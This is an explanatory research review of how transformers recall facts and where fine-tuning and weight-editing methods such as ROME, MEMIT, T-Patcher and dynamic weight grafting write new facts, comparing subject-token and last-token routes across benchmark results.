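# Where fine-tuning and weight editing write new facts: the entity's representation or the prompt that taught them

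## How a transformer recalls a fact, and two places to write a new one

Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict what comes next in a text, and they pick up facts from the large amounts of writing they are trained on. Given the words "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", a typical model will produce "Paris". Researchers usually split such a fact into a subject (the Eiffel Tower), a relation (the city where something is located) and an object (Paris). Because some facts change after training and others were wrong in the training text, developers look for ways to give a trained model a new object for an existing subject and relation without retraining it from scratch.

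Existing methods usually get the model to state the new fact in the wording used to teach it, but they have more difficulty with rewordings. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) compared several methods on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using false facts that the model was unlikely to have seen. After a constrained form of fine-tuning (further training on the new statement), the model gave the new object a higher probability than the old one on 99.1% of the trained prompts, but on only 48.7% of rewordings. Before any editing, both figures were between 22% and 25%.

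The point at which the new fact enters the model's computation may explain such gaps. The model may produce the fact while processing the subject's name, which makes it available to everything later in the text, or only at the end of a prompt that resembles the training text. These are the two candidates because of how a transformer, the network design behind most current language models, recalls a fact it already has.

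### The parts of a transformer

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words (GPT-2 cuts the name Pietro Mennea into Piet, ro, Men and nea), and gives each token a vector of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL. Each layer adds its output to the vector it received, and the running total for a token is its residual stream. Its value at a particular layer also goes by the name hidden state. For token i and layer l, leaving out details such as normalisation:

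h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

Here a is the output of the layer's attention, and m is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward layer).

Attention is the only part that moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads. For a given token, a head computes a weight for each token it can access, then takes the weighted sum of transformed copies of their hidden states. The MLP processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Meng and colleagues treat the second matrix as a memory in which the input vector is a key and the output vector is the value stored under it.

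Language models of this type also have a causal mask, which sets the attention weight on every later token to zero, so a token's hidden state can depend only on that token and the text before it. This holds at every layer, because the states each layer takes as input are limited in the same way. In "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", the state at "Tower" would be the same if the rest of the prompt were about the tower's height. But in "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the relation comes before the name, so the state at "Merkel" can already reflect it.

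After the last layer, the model uses only the final token's hidden state to compute a probability for every possible next token. So anything it has computed about the tower at "Tower" must reach the final "of" before it can affect the answer.

### Recall in three steps

The usual account of how a transformer recalls a fact comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), which studied GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. Both models are now old, and the account has needed some revision since, but it is still the clearest starting point.

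As the model processes "Tower", the last token of the subject, the MLPs in the early layers add information about many attributes of the Eiffel Tower to the hidden state. Geva and colleagues call this enrichment. Information about the relation moves from "located in the city" to the final token, "of". Attention heads in the upper layers then use that information to extract the matching attribute from the hidden state at "Tower", and the model answers "Paris".

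The first evidence that the subject's last token matters in this way came a year before the account itself. Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, which runs the model three times on the same prompt. In the clean run, they run the model normally and save all its hidden states. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which removes most of the information about the subject. In the last run, they repeat the corruption but restore one clean hidden state at a chosen token and layer, then measure how far the probability of the correct object recovers.

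Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise cut the average probability of the right object from 27.0% to about 8.5%. Restoring a single state at the last subject token, around layer 15, recovered 8.7 percentage points. This early site was the new finding; states just before the answer also had large effects, as expected. To separate the components, Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of ten neighbouring MLPs or ten neighbouring attention layers. At the last subject token, the MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention 1.6, whereas attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. When they held the MLP outputs at their corrupted values, restoring the lowest layers no longer helped. Evidently, the answer depended on how the middle MLPs processed the subject. The pattern has exceptions. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", and the last word had little effect.

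Causal tracing is reasonable evidence about which states carry a fact when the model recalls it, but it is a poor guide to which layer will best accept a new one. Meng and colleagues found that, on average, edits worked best when aimed at the last subject token in the middle layers, which matched the tracing. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) checked 652 facts in GPT-J individually and found no such match. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in how well an edit took, and adding the tracing result for that fact and layer raised the figure only to 94.8%.

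Geva and colleagues traced how information reaches the final token using attention knockout, which blocks that token from attending to chosen earlier tokens over a window of neighbouring layers (nine in GPT-2 XL, five in GPT-J). They applied it to about 1,200 prompts per model that the model completed correctly. Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, cut it by 35–45% in earlier layers. The relation therefore reaches the final token before the subject's information does, whether the prompt names the subject at its start or later on.

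To measure enrichment, they projected the hidden state onto the vocabulary, took the 50 top-scoring tokens, and calculated the share that came from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For "Iron Man", the top tokens in GPT-2 XL included Marvel, Ultron and Stark. At the last subject token, this share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs at that token lowered it by about 88%, while switching off attention lowered it by less than 30%. They acknowledge that the projection is only an approximation, especially in the early layers, but the gap between the two interventions is large.

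In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer extracted the answer for 68.2% of prompts, meaning that it added a vector to the final token whose top-scoring token was the answer. MLPs at the final token did the same for 31.3%. The answer's average rank in the subject's state was about 1,000, so the heads were selecting one attribute from many rather than copying the top-ranked token. For some facts, the heads' weights also encoded the link between subject and attribute. Evidence from 2023 therefore already suggested that the model drew on stored associations at both the subject and the final token.

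### What newer models changed

Later work supports this order of events. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) tested four models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Phi families by activation patching, which replaces a hidden state in one run with the state from another. Suppose one prompt asks for the capital of France and the other for the capital of Japan. In the early and middle layers, replacing the state at "France" with the state at "Japan" switched the answer in 90–100% of cases, while replacing the final token's state did so in about 2.4%. In the late layers, replacing the final token's state switched the answer in 88–97% of cases, and replacing the country's state did so in 2–4%. At the final token, information about the relation took effect 10 to 16 layers before information about the particular country.

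The idea that a fact sits in a few particular MLP layers has held up less well. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, froze the subject's hidden state at some layer and passed the frozen vector to all the layers above. The models still answered correctly when the freeze came early, on average around layer 5 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. So enrichment does finish early, but it took several layers working together, often with gaps between them. For about 80% of facts, a search found a different set of layers that also sufficed. It is unclear whether the models use these backup paths in normal operation.

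Early attention layers may also contribute more to recall in some models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated causal tracing on small models from several families. Early MLPs stood out in GPT-2 XL and a Llama model, as before, but early attention layers stood out in Qwen and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. The evidence is somewhat mixed, since severing those attention layers had little effect and the difference between models reappeared only under a harsher intervention, setting the layers' outputs to zero. It is still enough to make "mid-layer MLPs" a poor general description of where facts are stored, and "fairly early layers, at the subject's tokens" a safer one.

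### Two routes for a new fact

Suppose someone wants the model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of the model's weights, in many small steps, to raise the probability of each token of the new text given the tokens before it. LoRA, a variant from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), trains fewer parameters. It freezes each original weight matrix W and trains only a small correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes Wx + BAx. Locate-then-edit methods instead calculate a change to chosen MLP matrices so that a chosen input vector yields a chosen output vector. The first well-known one is ROME, which Meng and colleagues built on their tracing results.

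A transformer applies the same weights at every token, so a change to the weights has no position in the prompt. Its effect does. Write S for the computation that produces the subject's hidden states, and R for everything the model does afterwards with those states and the rest of the prompt, q. Before the change,

R(S(Eiffel Tower), q) = Paris.

There are two simple ways to turn the answer into Rome. In the subject-token route, the change acts while the model processes "Eiffel Tower". S becomes S′, the state at "Tower" now carries Rome as the tower's city, and the old machinery for reading out a city does the rest:

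R(S′(Eiffel Tower), q) = Rome.

In the last-token route, the state at "Tower" stays as it was and still carries Paris. The change acts at the final "of", just before the answer, where the model now produces Rome from the combination of this subject and this kind of prompt:

R′(S(Eiffel Tower), q) = Rome.

The last-token route still depends on the subject, because attention has to bring enough information to the final token to distinguish the Eiffel Tower from the Louvre. But the new city appears only at the final token, never in the subject's state.

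Meng and colleagues ran something close to this comparison, with this same fact, in GPT-2 XL. One edit used ROME on the MLP at layer 18, aimed at the subject's last token. The other fine-tuned the attention weights at layer 33, where tracing had shown that attention at the end of the prompt mattered most. Both edited models placed the tower in Rome when given the original prompt. For a prompt about what the Eiffel Tower is, the ROME model's output described it as the symbol of Rome, while the attention-edited model's output described it as a symbol of France and mentioned Paris. For a prompt about what stands across from the tower, the ROME model produced St. Peter's Basilica and the attention-edited model produced the Eiffel Tower. These are single samples of generated text, though the attention edit also did worse on rewordings across a larger set of facts. The attention edit is also an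 imperfect case of the last-token route, because the altered weights at layer 33 act on the subject's tokens as well as on the final one.

A real change can also combine the two routes. S and R may each shift part of the way towards Rome, with neither shift enough alone, or either shift may be enough without the other. Later research makes such mixtures plausible. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) describes a body of work in which several mechanisms add up to produce a recalled fact. Nothing built into fine-tuning favours one route, since it alters many layers at once and its objective scores only the predicted tokens. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) call the two routes "enrichment" and "recall". They ran chosen tokens with fine-tuned weights and found that either route can be enough in some models and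 sentences, and that the two together nearly restore the fine-tuned model's accuracy.

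## What each storage route predicts for aliases, paraphrases and related entities

Once a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" with "Rome", one can test the change with many other questions. The two routes predict different answers to only some of them. The table below assumes that this sentence was the trained prompt and that the edit used only one route.

| Query | Example, with the correct answer after the edit | Subject-token route | Last-token route |
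|---|---|---|---|
| Trained prompt | "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" (Rome) | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Rewording after the subject | "The Eiffel Tower stands in the middle of" (Rome) | Succeeds if the model reads out the city as usual | Succeeds only if the new ending has a similar effect to the trained one |
| Rewording before the subject | "As every guidebook explains, the Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" (Rome) | Succeeds if the altered state at "Tower" still triggers the change | Usually succeeds, because the ending is the same |
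| Alias | "La Dame de Fer is located in the city of" (Rome) | Fails unless the alias leads to a similar state before the changed layers | Can succeed, because the ending is the same |
| Subject described but not named | "The tallest structure at the 1889 World's Fair is located in the city of" (Rome) | Fails unless the model identifies the tower before the changed layers | Can succeed, because the ending is the same |
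| New object as a bridge | "The Eiffel Tower stands in a city on the river" (Tiber) | Can succeed | Fails, probably with the old answer (Seine) |
| Reversed question | "The best-known iron tower in Rome is the" (Eiffel Tower) | Fails | Fails |
| Another relation of the same subject | "The Eiffel Tower opened in the year" (still 1889) | May change by mistake | Stays the same unless the prompt resembles the trained one |

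The bridge question separates the routes best. To answer "Tiber", the model must retrieve Rome early enough to look up the river in its remaining layers, and under the last-token route Rome appears too late for that. A wrong answer is weaker evidence for the last-token route, because a model may fail the second step even when the fact is in the subject's state. Damage to other facts about the tower points towards the subject-token route, because a subject-token edit changes a state that every later question about the tower depends on. Rewordings, aliases and descriptions are less informative, since an edit by either route can pass or fail them depending on the details, and the trained prompt and the reversed question don't help separate the routes at all.

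### Rewordings

Because of the causal mask, every prompt that begins "The Eiffel Tower" produces the same state at "Tower". This remains true after any edit to the weights. Suppose an edited model answers "Rome" to the trained prompt and "Paris" to "The Eiffel Tower stands in the middle of". The state at "Tower" is identical in both runs, so the failure must come afterwards, when the model reads the fact out.

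Two explanations remain. The state may still carry Paris, with the final token producing Rome only after the trained wording. Or the state may carry Rome in a form that attention retrieves for "is located in the city of" but not for other ways of asking about location. So an edit's failure on a reworded prompt doesn't establish that it used the last-token route.

Text before the subject changes the state at "Tower", so an edit fitted to one version of that state may not trigger on another. Meng and colleagues allowed for this in ROME by averaging the vector that triggers the edit over 50 random openings, each 2 to 10 tokens long. An edit at the final token should depend less on the opening if the ending stays the same. If a prompt ends with the subject's name, the subject's last token is also the final token, so the test cannot distinguish the routes.

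Deng, Wei and colleagues (2024) make the most direct comparison in *Everything Is Editable*. They applied ROME and MEMIT, an extension of ROME that spreads the change over several layers, at two positions each, the last token of the subject and the last token of the question. They tested the edits on KEBench, a benchmark that pairs each question with a paraphrase.

| Method and position | Original question | Paraphrased question |
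|---|---|---|
| ROME, subject | 77.9% | 68.4% |
| ROME, end of question | 44.1% | 23.6% |
| MEMIT, subject | 74.8% | 64.3% |
| MEMIT, end of question | 37.6% | 27.1% |

When ROME made the edit at the subject, its score on paraphrases was 88% of its score on the original questions. When it made the edit at the last token of the question, the ratio was 54%. For MEMIT, the ratios were 86% and 72%. Both methods therefore lost more to rewording at the last token, as the table predicts. But edits there also scored lower on the original questions, and some of the loss may come from using the methods at a position they weren't designed for.

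Results from Deng and colleagues' own method, UnKE, make the second explanation more plausible. UnKE also writes at the question's last token, and it penalises any change to the states of the tokens before it. However, it trains a whole transformer layer, including attention, whereas ROME changes a single matrix. UnKE scored 94.3% on the original questions and 86.4% on the paraphrases, so an edit at the final token can still work when the question is reworded.

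A model can reproduce new information without being able to use it reliably. Deng and colleagues also taught Llama 2 7B long free-text answers. With UnKE, the model reproduced them almost word for word but scored only 42.5 out of 100 on smaller questions about their content. It scored about 94.6 when the text was in its prompt instead. ROME did worse than UnKE on both measures, so this weakness is not limited to edits at the last token.

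### Aliases

An alias replaces the subject's tokens. "Prince Roger Nelson" ends in "Nelson", and the state there may not resemble the state at "Prince". If someone edits the fact about the singer's siblings through the state at "Prince", the edit carries over to his other names only if they lead to similar states before the layers where the change acts. The last-token route can have an advantage here, because an alias test usually leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged.

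Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, tested edited facts in GPT-J by replacing the subject of each question with an alias or synonym. ROME gave the new answer to 37.4% of these questions and MEMIT to 27.7%. Both scored about 99% on the trained questions, and on rewordings ROME scored 94.9% and MEMIT 87.2%. T-Patcher, which adds one trained neuron to the model's last MLP for each fact, scored 96.7% on the aliases. It can only use the last-token route because there is no later layer to read the subject's state, so the neuron affects an answer only at the token that produces it.

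A much more favourable picture comes from Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, draws 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects from the database Wikidata. It tests six kinds of consequence. If an edit gives Prince a new sibling, they are:

- Logical generalisation: the new sibling should also have Prince as a sibling.
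- Compositionality I: the profession of Prince's sibling should now be the new sibling's profession. The new object is the bridge.
- Compositionality II: the new sibling should also be the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, a description of Prince.
- Subject aliasing: Prince Roger Nelson should have the new sibling too.
- Preservation: Tyka Nelson should still be Prince's sibling.
- Relation specificity: Prince's mother should stay the same.

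Cohen and colleagues found alias accuracy of at least 86.8% for every method and model they tried. The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap between their results and those of Yao and colleagues. Cohen and colleagues kept only test questions the model had answered correctly before the edit, which favours aliases the model already connects with the right facts. For those aliases, a change made under one name mostly carried over to the other. They also counted only edits that had succeeded on the trained fact, although this should make little difference for ROME on GPT-J.

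*The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) reports lower figures from a more recent rerun on 120 of the popular edits. ROME's alias score was 53% on GPT-2 XL and 73% on Llama 2 7B. It is hard to know how much to trust these scores, because in the same experiments a method that adjusts hidden states while the model runs scored 100% on aliases despite installing only 5% of its edits.

### Two methods that write in different places

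The contrast between ROME and T-Patcher extends to most of the other rows. These are the GPT-J results from Yao and colleagues, in per cent:

| Test | ROME, aimed at the subject | T-Patcher, in the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained question | 99.2 | 97.1 |
| Rewording | 94.9 | 95.0 |
| Alias | 37.4 | 96.7 |
| New object as a bridge | 50.9 | 3.1 |
| Reversed question | 46.4 | 33.6 |
| Other relations of the subject left unchanged | 78.9 | 91.5 |
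| Similar facts about other subjects left unchanged | 93.6 | 8.4 |

The results in the bridge row and the row on other relations match the routes' predictions. ROME's edits work much better when the new fact is an intermediate step towards another answer, and they do more damage to other facts about the subject. The gap on bridge questions is strikingly large, but this is not a controlled experiment, because the methods differ in more than position.

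The bottom row suggests why T-Patcher handles aliases so well. It comes from CounterFact, Meng and colleagues' collection of false facts, where the control questions resemble the edited ones. T-Patcher changed over 90% of the answers to these control questions, but fewer than 4% on a different dataset where the control questions were unrelated to the edits. Apparently the added neuron responds mostly to the kind of prompt, so the edit still applies when an alias replaces the subject's name, but also when a different entity's name does. *Relation Also Knows* (2024) describes an edit centred on the relation, which needs an extra term in its objective to confine the change to one subject.

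When Yao and colleagues fine-tuned the layer that ROME edits, the model gave the new answer to 73.0% of alias questions, nearly twice ROME's score. But only 12.9% of answers about the subject's other relations stayed the same, and the bridge score was 1.3%. A high alias score can therefore come from an overly broad change, so it means little without a check on neighbouring facts.

ROME also damages the subject's other facts more than the table above suggests. RippleEdits includes only facts that the model had right before the edit, but GPT-2 XL answered just 37.6% of the relation-specificity questions correctly after a ROME edit and 39.1% after a MEMIT edit.

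### Bridges and unnamed subjects

RippleEdits separates two kinds of two-step question. In one, the prompt names the edited subject and the model has to reason from the new object. In the other, the prompt describes the subject without naming it. Cohen and colleagues report these scores for GPT-2 XL, averaged over the three groups of facts. MEND, the third method, trains a second network to turn fine-tuning gradients into a more targeted weight change.

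| Method | New object as a bridge | Subject described but not named |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.9% | 37.7% |
| MEMIT | 35.3% | 39.1% |
| MEND | 17.0% | 13.6% |

The scores for described subjects are higher than one would expect from an edit tied to a name, and they have not replicated well. In the rerun by Cao and colleagues, ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning all scored between 0% and 4% on questions about described subjects, while ROME scored 20–22% when the new object was the bridge. This pattern is closer to what the subject-token route predicts. But the sample was small, since only 73 of the 120 edits came with a question about a described subject, and all of them concerned well-known subjects.

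Wrong answers also give some evidence of which route an edit uses. If an edit uses only the last-token route and a question fails to trigger the edit, the subject's state is intact and the model should give its old answer. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 failures of ROME for each of three models, and the model gave its old answer in only 20.5–27% of them. In the rest, it declined to answer, named something else or produced unrelated text. This fits a change to the subject's state that the rest of the model cannot use properly, although the sample mixes all kinds of test question.

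The models can often draw these inferences when the new fact is in the prompt. Cohen and colleagues added it there with the words "Imagine that", without changing the weights. On the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, this beat ROME by an average of 29 percentage points across the benchmark.

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) built a harder test, *MQUAKE*, from chains of two to four facts, with one or more edits in each chain. In one example, the edits make James Watt the creator of the film WALL-E and move the University of Glasgow to Beijing. The model must then name the city where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. Watt is the bridge from the first edit, and the second edit concerns a university that the question does not name. A single question can therefore cover two rows of the prediction table, and the overall score does not show which of them caused a failure.

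Before editing, GPT-J answered 40.5% of the multi-hop questions correctly. After ROME edits, it recalled 88.3% of the new facts one at a time but answered only 7.4% of the questions. With MEMIT, the figures were 96.2% and 7.0%. These scores are generous, because Zhong and colleagues wrote three versions of each question and gave credit if the model got any of them right.

Asking the model to write out its reasoning raised ROME's score to 19.9%, but written steps make the test less informative about how the fact is stored. Once the model has written "James Watt", the next step can start from the name in the text, so a fact stored by either route may be enough to reach the answer.

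### Reversed questions

The reversed question gives the object and asks for the subject. "The best-known iron tower in Rome is the" contains neither the subject's name nor the ending of the training prompt. Neither route changes what the model computes at "Rome", so neither predicts that it will answer "Eiffel Tower". This failure is called the reversal curse, in which a model that learns "A is B" often cannot produce A when given B. Both routes predict it, so observing it does not help to choose between them.

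Yao and colleagues' results only partly agree with these predictions. On reversed questions, MEND scored 0% and fine-tuning 8.1%, while a method that puts the new fact and some worked examples in the prompt scored 93.0%. But ROME and MEMIT scored 46–48%, more than either route predicts. Yao and colleagues report no score for the unedited model on these questions, so it is unclear how much of the 46–48% came from the edits.

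The lack of a baseline matters because an edited model can score no better than the unedited one. *UNIEDIT* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 311,142 edits whose test questions cover rewordings, aliases, reversals and multi-step chains, often in combination. An answer counts as correct if its tokens are among the model's five most likely predictions. On Llama 3.1 8B, ROME scored 51.4% on these questions, while the unedited model scored 51.8%. AlphaEdit, a later method that restricts the weight change to protect existing knowledge, scored 55.1%.

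Chen and colleagues print outputs from GPT-2 XL that show the reversal problem. One edit taught the model that the database language PL/Lua follows the procedural programming paradigm. When prompted for a language that follows this paradigm, the models edited with ROME and AlphaEdit began with the same words as the unedited model and did not mention PL/Lua.

Fine-tuning a single layer scored 69.0% on Llama 3.1 8B, higher than either method. Some of the edit sentences include the alias that the test uses, such as "geotechnics" for geotechnical engineering, so part of the benchmark is easier than it looks. The score also combines questions that distinguish the two storage routes with questions that don't, so the 17-point gain over the unedited model could have come from either kind of question.

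## Which token positions a fine-tuned fact is retrieved from

Benchmark scores give only indirect evidence of where a new fact enters the computation, because they depend only on the final answer. Researchers who have both the original model and its fine-tuned version can test this more directly by applying the fine-tuned changes at only some token positions and checking whether the model still produces the new fact.

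### Why activation patching cannot separate the routes

Activation patching runs the same prompt through both models, copies a hidden state from the fine-tuned run into the original model's run, and checks whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. A change doesn't necessarily show that the fact was retrieved at that token position, because a hidden state is a running total that includes whatever attention has already collected from other tokens.

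Suppose that copying the final token's upper-layer state from the altered model into the original model makes the original answer "Rome". Both routes predict this result, either because the altered weights produced Rome at the final token or because attention had already brought it over from the state at "Tower" by that layer.

Copying from a lower layer doesn't solve the problem, because the original weights then compute all the remaining layers at the final token, and a fact that the altered upper layers would have produced never appears. Patching also overwrites whatever the receiving model had computed at that point, which may include information that its attention needs to find the answer.

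### Changing the weights token by token

Nief and colleagues swap weights instead of hidden states. Their method, dynamic weight grafting, uses a mask γ that contains a zero or a one for every component c of the model and every token t:

weights of c at token t = fine-tuned weights if γ(c, t) = 1, original weights if γ(c, t) = 0

A component can range from one matrix to a whole layer. Earlier grafting methods used the same mask for every token in the text, so they could identify which weights matter but not at which tokens.

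To apply the mask, they process the prompt one token at a time, load the weights chosen for each token, and save the vectors that later tokens need for attention. Attention to an earlier token therefore uses vectors computed with that token's chosen weights. The grafted component adds to the current hidden state what the fine-tuned weights would add for that input, so the contributions of earlier components are kept.

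This makes it possible to run each route alone. Using the fine-tuned weights at the subject's tokens and the original weights everywhere else gives R(S′(subject), q), the subject-token route. Using the fine-tuned weights only at the last token gives R′(S(subject), q), the last-token route.

### Results on invented film casts

Nief and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL, Pythia 2.8B, Gemma 1.1 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. They built three datasets of 1,000 made-up records, each describing a film and its cast. One dataset paired invented films with real actors, another used invented films and actors, and the third shuffled the casts of real films, so its facts contradicted what a model might already know. They turned each dataset into just under 10,000 training examples using five article-style templates and five short ones (two questions with answers and three plain statements).

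The test prompts included one actor's name but not the film, and the model had to complete them with the co-star's name. One prompt was a headline such as "Keanu Reeves starred in a movie with", and the other was a question followed by "A: An actor named". The measure was top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right name's token is among the model's five most likely next tokens.

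These are the results for the headline prompt, with invented films and real actors:

| Tokens that used fine-tuned weights | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|
| The first actor's name and the last token | Close to the fully fine-tuned model in all four models |
| The last token only | 53% in Gemma, against 100% with full fine-tuning; much weaker in GPT-2 XL and Pythia than in Gemma and Llama |
| The first actor's name only | 28% in GPT-2 XL, which had the strongest subject-token route |
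| Everything except the first actor's name | Higher than the last token alone in every model but Gemma, by a wide margin in GPT-2 XL and Pythia |
| Everything except the last token | Near zero in Gemma, Llama and Pythia; much higher in GPT-2 XL |
| Everything except the name and the last token | Near zero in all four models, like the original model |

Fine-tuned weights at either position can therefore be enough for some facts, and they are necessary in at least one of the two. In Gemma, the last token alone accounts for about half of the facts, and most of the rest need fine-tuned weights at both positions. The subject's state matters more in GPT-2 XL. Nief and colleagues suggest that this may be because GPT-2 XL has more layers (48, against 16 in the Llama model and 18 in Gemma), and that attention in newer models may be better at retrieving a fact from a state that doesn't contain it.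 Both explanations are guesses, because the four models differ in so many ways. Still, much of the early editing research used GPT-2 XL, so its account of facts as stored at the subject may not apply as well to newer models.

The results for "everything except the first actor's name" complicate the two-route account, because in GPT-2 XL and Pythia the words between the name and the end of the prompt evidently contribute too. Nief and colleagues hypothesize that these tokens can also retrieve the fact and pass it to the last token, but they did not investigate this.

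They also checked whether the last token matters because of its position or because of the word itself. The headline ends in "with", a preposition that belongs to the relation, so the model might have learned to retrieve co-stars at that word. Results were similar for the question prompt, which ends in "named", a word that is neither a preposition nor part of the relation. However, one of the training templates also contains a question about who stars in a movie with the actor, followed by "A: An actor named". The question prompt is therefore close to the trained wording, and the last-token route should do best on such prompts.

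The pattern was much the same for invented actors and for real films with shuffled casts. It also held when fine-tuning used a tenth of the learning rate and mixed in ordinary web text and film reviews, although each route was then weaker on its own.

Top-5 accuracy makes each route look stronger than it would be in normal use. Nief and colleagues chose it because a grafted model often splits its probability between continuations such as a name, a film title or a word like "the". They print five random examples from Gemma with only the last token grafted. The right name was among the top five in four of them, but came first in only one. In another, the model gave "John" a probability of 90.1% and the correct "Uta" 0.8%, which still counts as a success. In one example with only the actor's name grafted, the model gave "a" 36.5% and the correct "Robert" 1.6%. A top-5 accuracy like 53% is good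 evidence that information about the new fact reached the output, but the model would have stated the fact less than 53% of the time.

### Separating the fact from the task

Fine-tuning on film casts teaches a model both who appeared with whom and how to answer this kind of question. A graft transfers both, so Nief and colleagues used the reversal curse to separate them. They trained one model only on sentences in which, for example, Werner Herzog comes before Nicolas Cage, and another on sentences in both orders. Both models learn the names and the format, but only the second learns to name Herzog when given Cage. They then ran the one-way model with selected components at the last token replaced by those from the two-way model.

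The MLPs and the attention output matrix mattered most. The output matrix converts what the attention heads have collected into the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. Grafting only these components worked nearly as well as grafting the MLPs and the complete attention mechanism. Most of the effect came from the last quarter of the layers. Without the output matrix, top-5 accuracy fell by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama. The two halves of the MLP, which roughly correspond to recognising an input and writing an output, each recovered some of the accuracy, but good performance required both.

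So once the model knew the task, learning a new fact hardly changed the weights that decide which tokens to attend to. It mainly changed how the model processed the collected information. This differs somewhat from the account by Geva and colleagues, in which blocking attention impaired recall more than blocking MLPs did. Nief and colleagues attribute the difference to their method, which leaves earlier computations in place. It may also arise because they studied newly trained facts, whereas Geva and colleagues studied facts from pretraining.

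Another experiment combined three models: the original, a "task" model trained on similar text about other actors and films, and a "relation" model trained on the facts in the test. At the last token, the upper half of the layers used attention from the task model, and output matrices and MLPs from the relation model. At the first actor's name, all the grafted components came from the task model.

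This hybrid scored 63% in Gemma and 34% in Llama when it used the task model's attention at the name. The components grafted there came from a model that had never seen the tested facts, so the facts must have entered at the last token. This is probably the study's clearest evidence that a fine-tuned fact can be retrieved at the last token.

Grafting the task model's attention at the name improved the results, while grafting its MLPs there made little difference. Fine-tuned weights at the name can therefore help even when they add nothing about the particular co-star. Some of the improvement from grafting both positions in the first experiment may come from this general effect rather than from a fact stored in the subject's state.

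### Real articles and untested questions

Templates don't closely resemble the text developers usually train models on, so Nief and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma on twenty Wikipedia articles about films released after the model, and on five language-model rewrites of each article. Grafting the name and the last token together again came close to the full fine-tuned result, while grafting everything else did no better than the original model. Each route alone recovered less than it had on the synthetic data, so they reported top-50 accuracy alongside top-5. This is a useful check but not a strong replication, because it covers only twenty films and the model might have encountered some of them in its original training.

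All four models are small by current standards. The graft itself can also cause failures, because the original weights at the last token may be unable to use a state that fine-tuned weights produced at the subject's name, even if that state encodes the co-star. So the near-zero scores for "everything except the last token" don't prove that the co-star was missing from the subject's state.

The prompts also contained only single-step questions that used the actor's name from training. None used an alias, so it remains unclear whether the last-token route in these models would work for an actor under another name. The experiments do not establish whether a fact that appears at the last token can be used as a step towards another answer. Researchers have studied that question by patching a model's late states back into its earlier layers.

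### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

Hase and colleagues compared causal tracing with editing and found that the choice of layer mattered far more to an edit's success than the tracing result did. This is the main objection to using results like these as a reason to edit the weights where the model retrieves a fact.

ROME and MEMIT usually edit somewhere in layers 4–9 of GPT-J. Tracing placed many of Hase and colleagues' 652 facts elsewhere, for example in layers 1–3 or 16–20, but edits in the usual range still worked. At layer 6, ROME's default, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a stronger tracing effect at that layer (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

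One weakness of this comparison is that ROME succeeded almost everywhere. Its average score on the trained prompt was above 96% at every layer they tested except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. The failure at the last layer may account for much of the apparent importance of layer choice. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals:

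- erasing a known fact;
- making the model more confident of a known fact;
- changing the answer to the one the model gives when noise hides the subject;
- forcing the correct answer despite the noise, which closely resembles causal tracing itself.

Across all these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. It added the most on the task that resembled tracing, and even there, editing an early-to-middle layer regardless of the tracing result worked better.

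Hase and colleagues propose that many layers could store a fact, and only some happen to do so. An edit at one layer can then override what the others contribute. This fits the redundancy that Hochman and colleagues found in recall.

More recent work supports the objection. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited facts at every layer of GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 3 12B with a variant of ROME. They compared the best layer for each individual fact with the best single layer for a whole dataset. The single layer was usually almost as good. The largest gaps were on WikiBio, a dataset of biographical text:

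| Choice of layer | GPT-2 XL | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Best layer for each fact | 89.0% | 93.0% |
| Best single layer for all facts | 82.6% | 85.4% |
| Layer chosen by causal tracing | 68.9% | 68.2% |

These scores measure success only on the trained prompt, so a layer that does well here may not be the best one for aliases or multi-step questions.

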